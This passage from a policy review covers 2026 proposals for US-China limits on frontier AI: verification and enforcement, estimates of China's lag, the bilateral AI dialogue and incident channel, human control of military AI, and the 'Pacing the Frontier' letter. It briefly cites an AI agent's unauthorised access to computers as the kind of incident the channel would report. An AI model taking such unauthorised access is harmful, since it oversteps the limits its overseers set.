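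The agreement would not require countries to trust one another. The United States and China would each use their own spies and satellites as well as the shared inspectors, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. Members that found a violation could start with sanctions, then disrupt the project in other ways. Chips at monitored sites would also be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement.

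Enforcement is the least convincing part of this approach when the violator is powerful. Sanctions might work against a small country, but attacking a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. A government that knew this might doubt that anyone would carry out a threat to attack.

Countries may also refuse to join. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that other countries would follow to get access to chips. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the best Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

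A slowdown might reduce the American lead over China less than a complete halt would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers rely so much on American progress that they would slow down too. It puts the American lead at about nine months, including two months for unreleased models. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, halving American compute would leave a lead of almost six months. The lead might shrink by less if Chinese companies also had fewer new American models and methods to copy.

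This is a useful reply to the claim that any American restraint would let China take the lead. It does not support a long unilateral halt, because Chinese companies could eventually overtake American companies that had stopped. It also relies on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese companies gain from copying.

### Talks between the United States and China

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI, but not about limits on chips or training. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it a dialogue on AI. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the White House's name for the dialogue does not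 mean they are negotiating a ban on superintelligence.

The incident channel is modest but still needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which were serious enough to share. He suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could qualify.

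Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying, more generally, that AI should remain under human control.

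A commitment like this could apply to the small military models that the MIRI draft would allow, because it concerns how armies use AI rather than how much compute it needs. But if "major action" covers only nuclear weapons or large attacks, a drone like Russia's V2U could still choose its own targets. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a human had really made a decision.

On the same day, Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also took effect that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. In these conditions,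 the two countries seem able to agree to exchange warnings, but not to inspect each other's data centres.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

The AI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a treaty or for the research to be slowed yet, and they did not say whether the tools should restrict chips, training or particular capabilities. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the launch on 28 July, and the number of signatories later rose to 1,171.

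They argue that each company and country faces too much competition to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up. A pact between competitors is also legally risky, because competition law often forbids companies to restrict output together. By November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was advising companies on how to reduce that risk.

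Congress could require a slowdown, but the president opposes one. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. An AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. To override a veto, its supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House.

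Wiblin, who wants stronger AI rules, thinks narrower measures have a better chance. He suggests protecting model weights from theft, tightening export controls, and requiring that incidents be reported to Congress. Such a reporting law could also give the American government the information it would need to use the incident channel with China.
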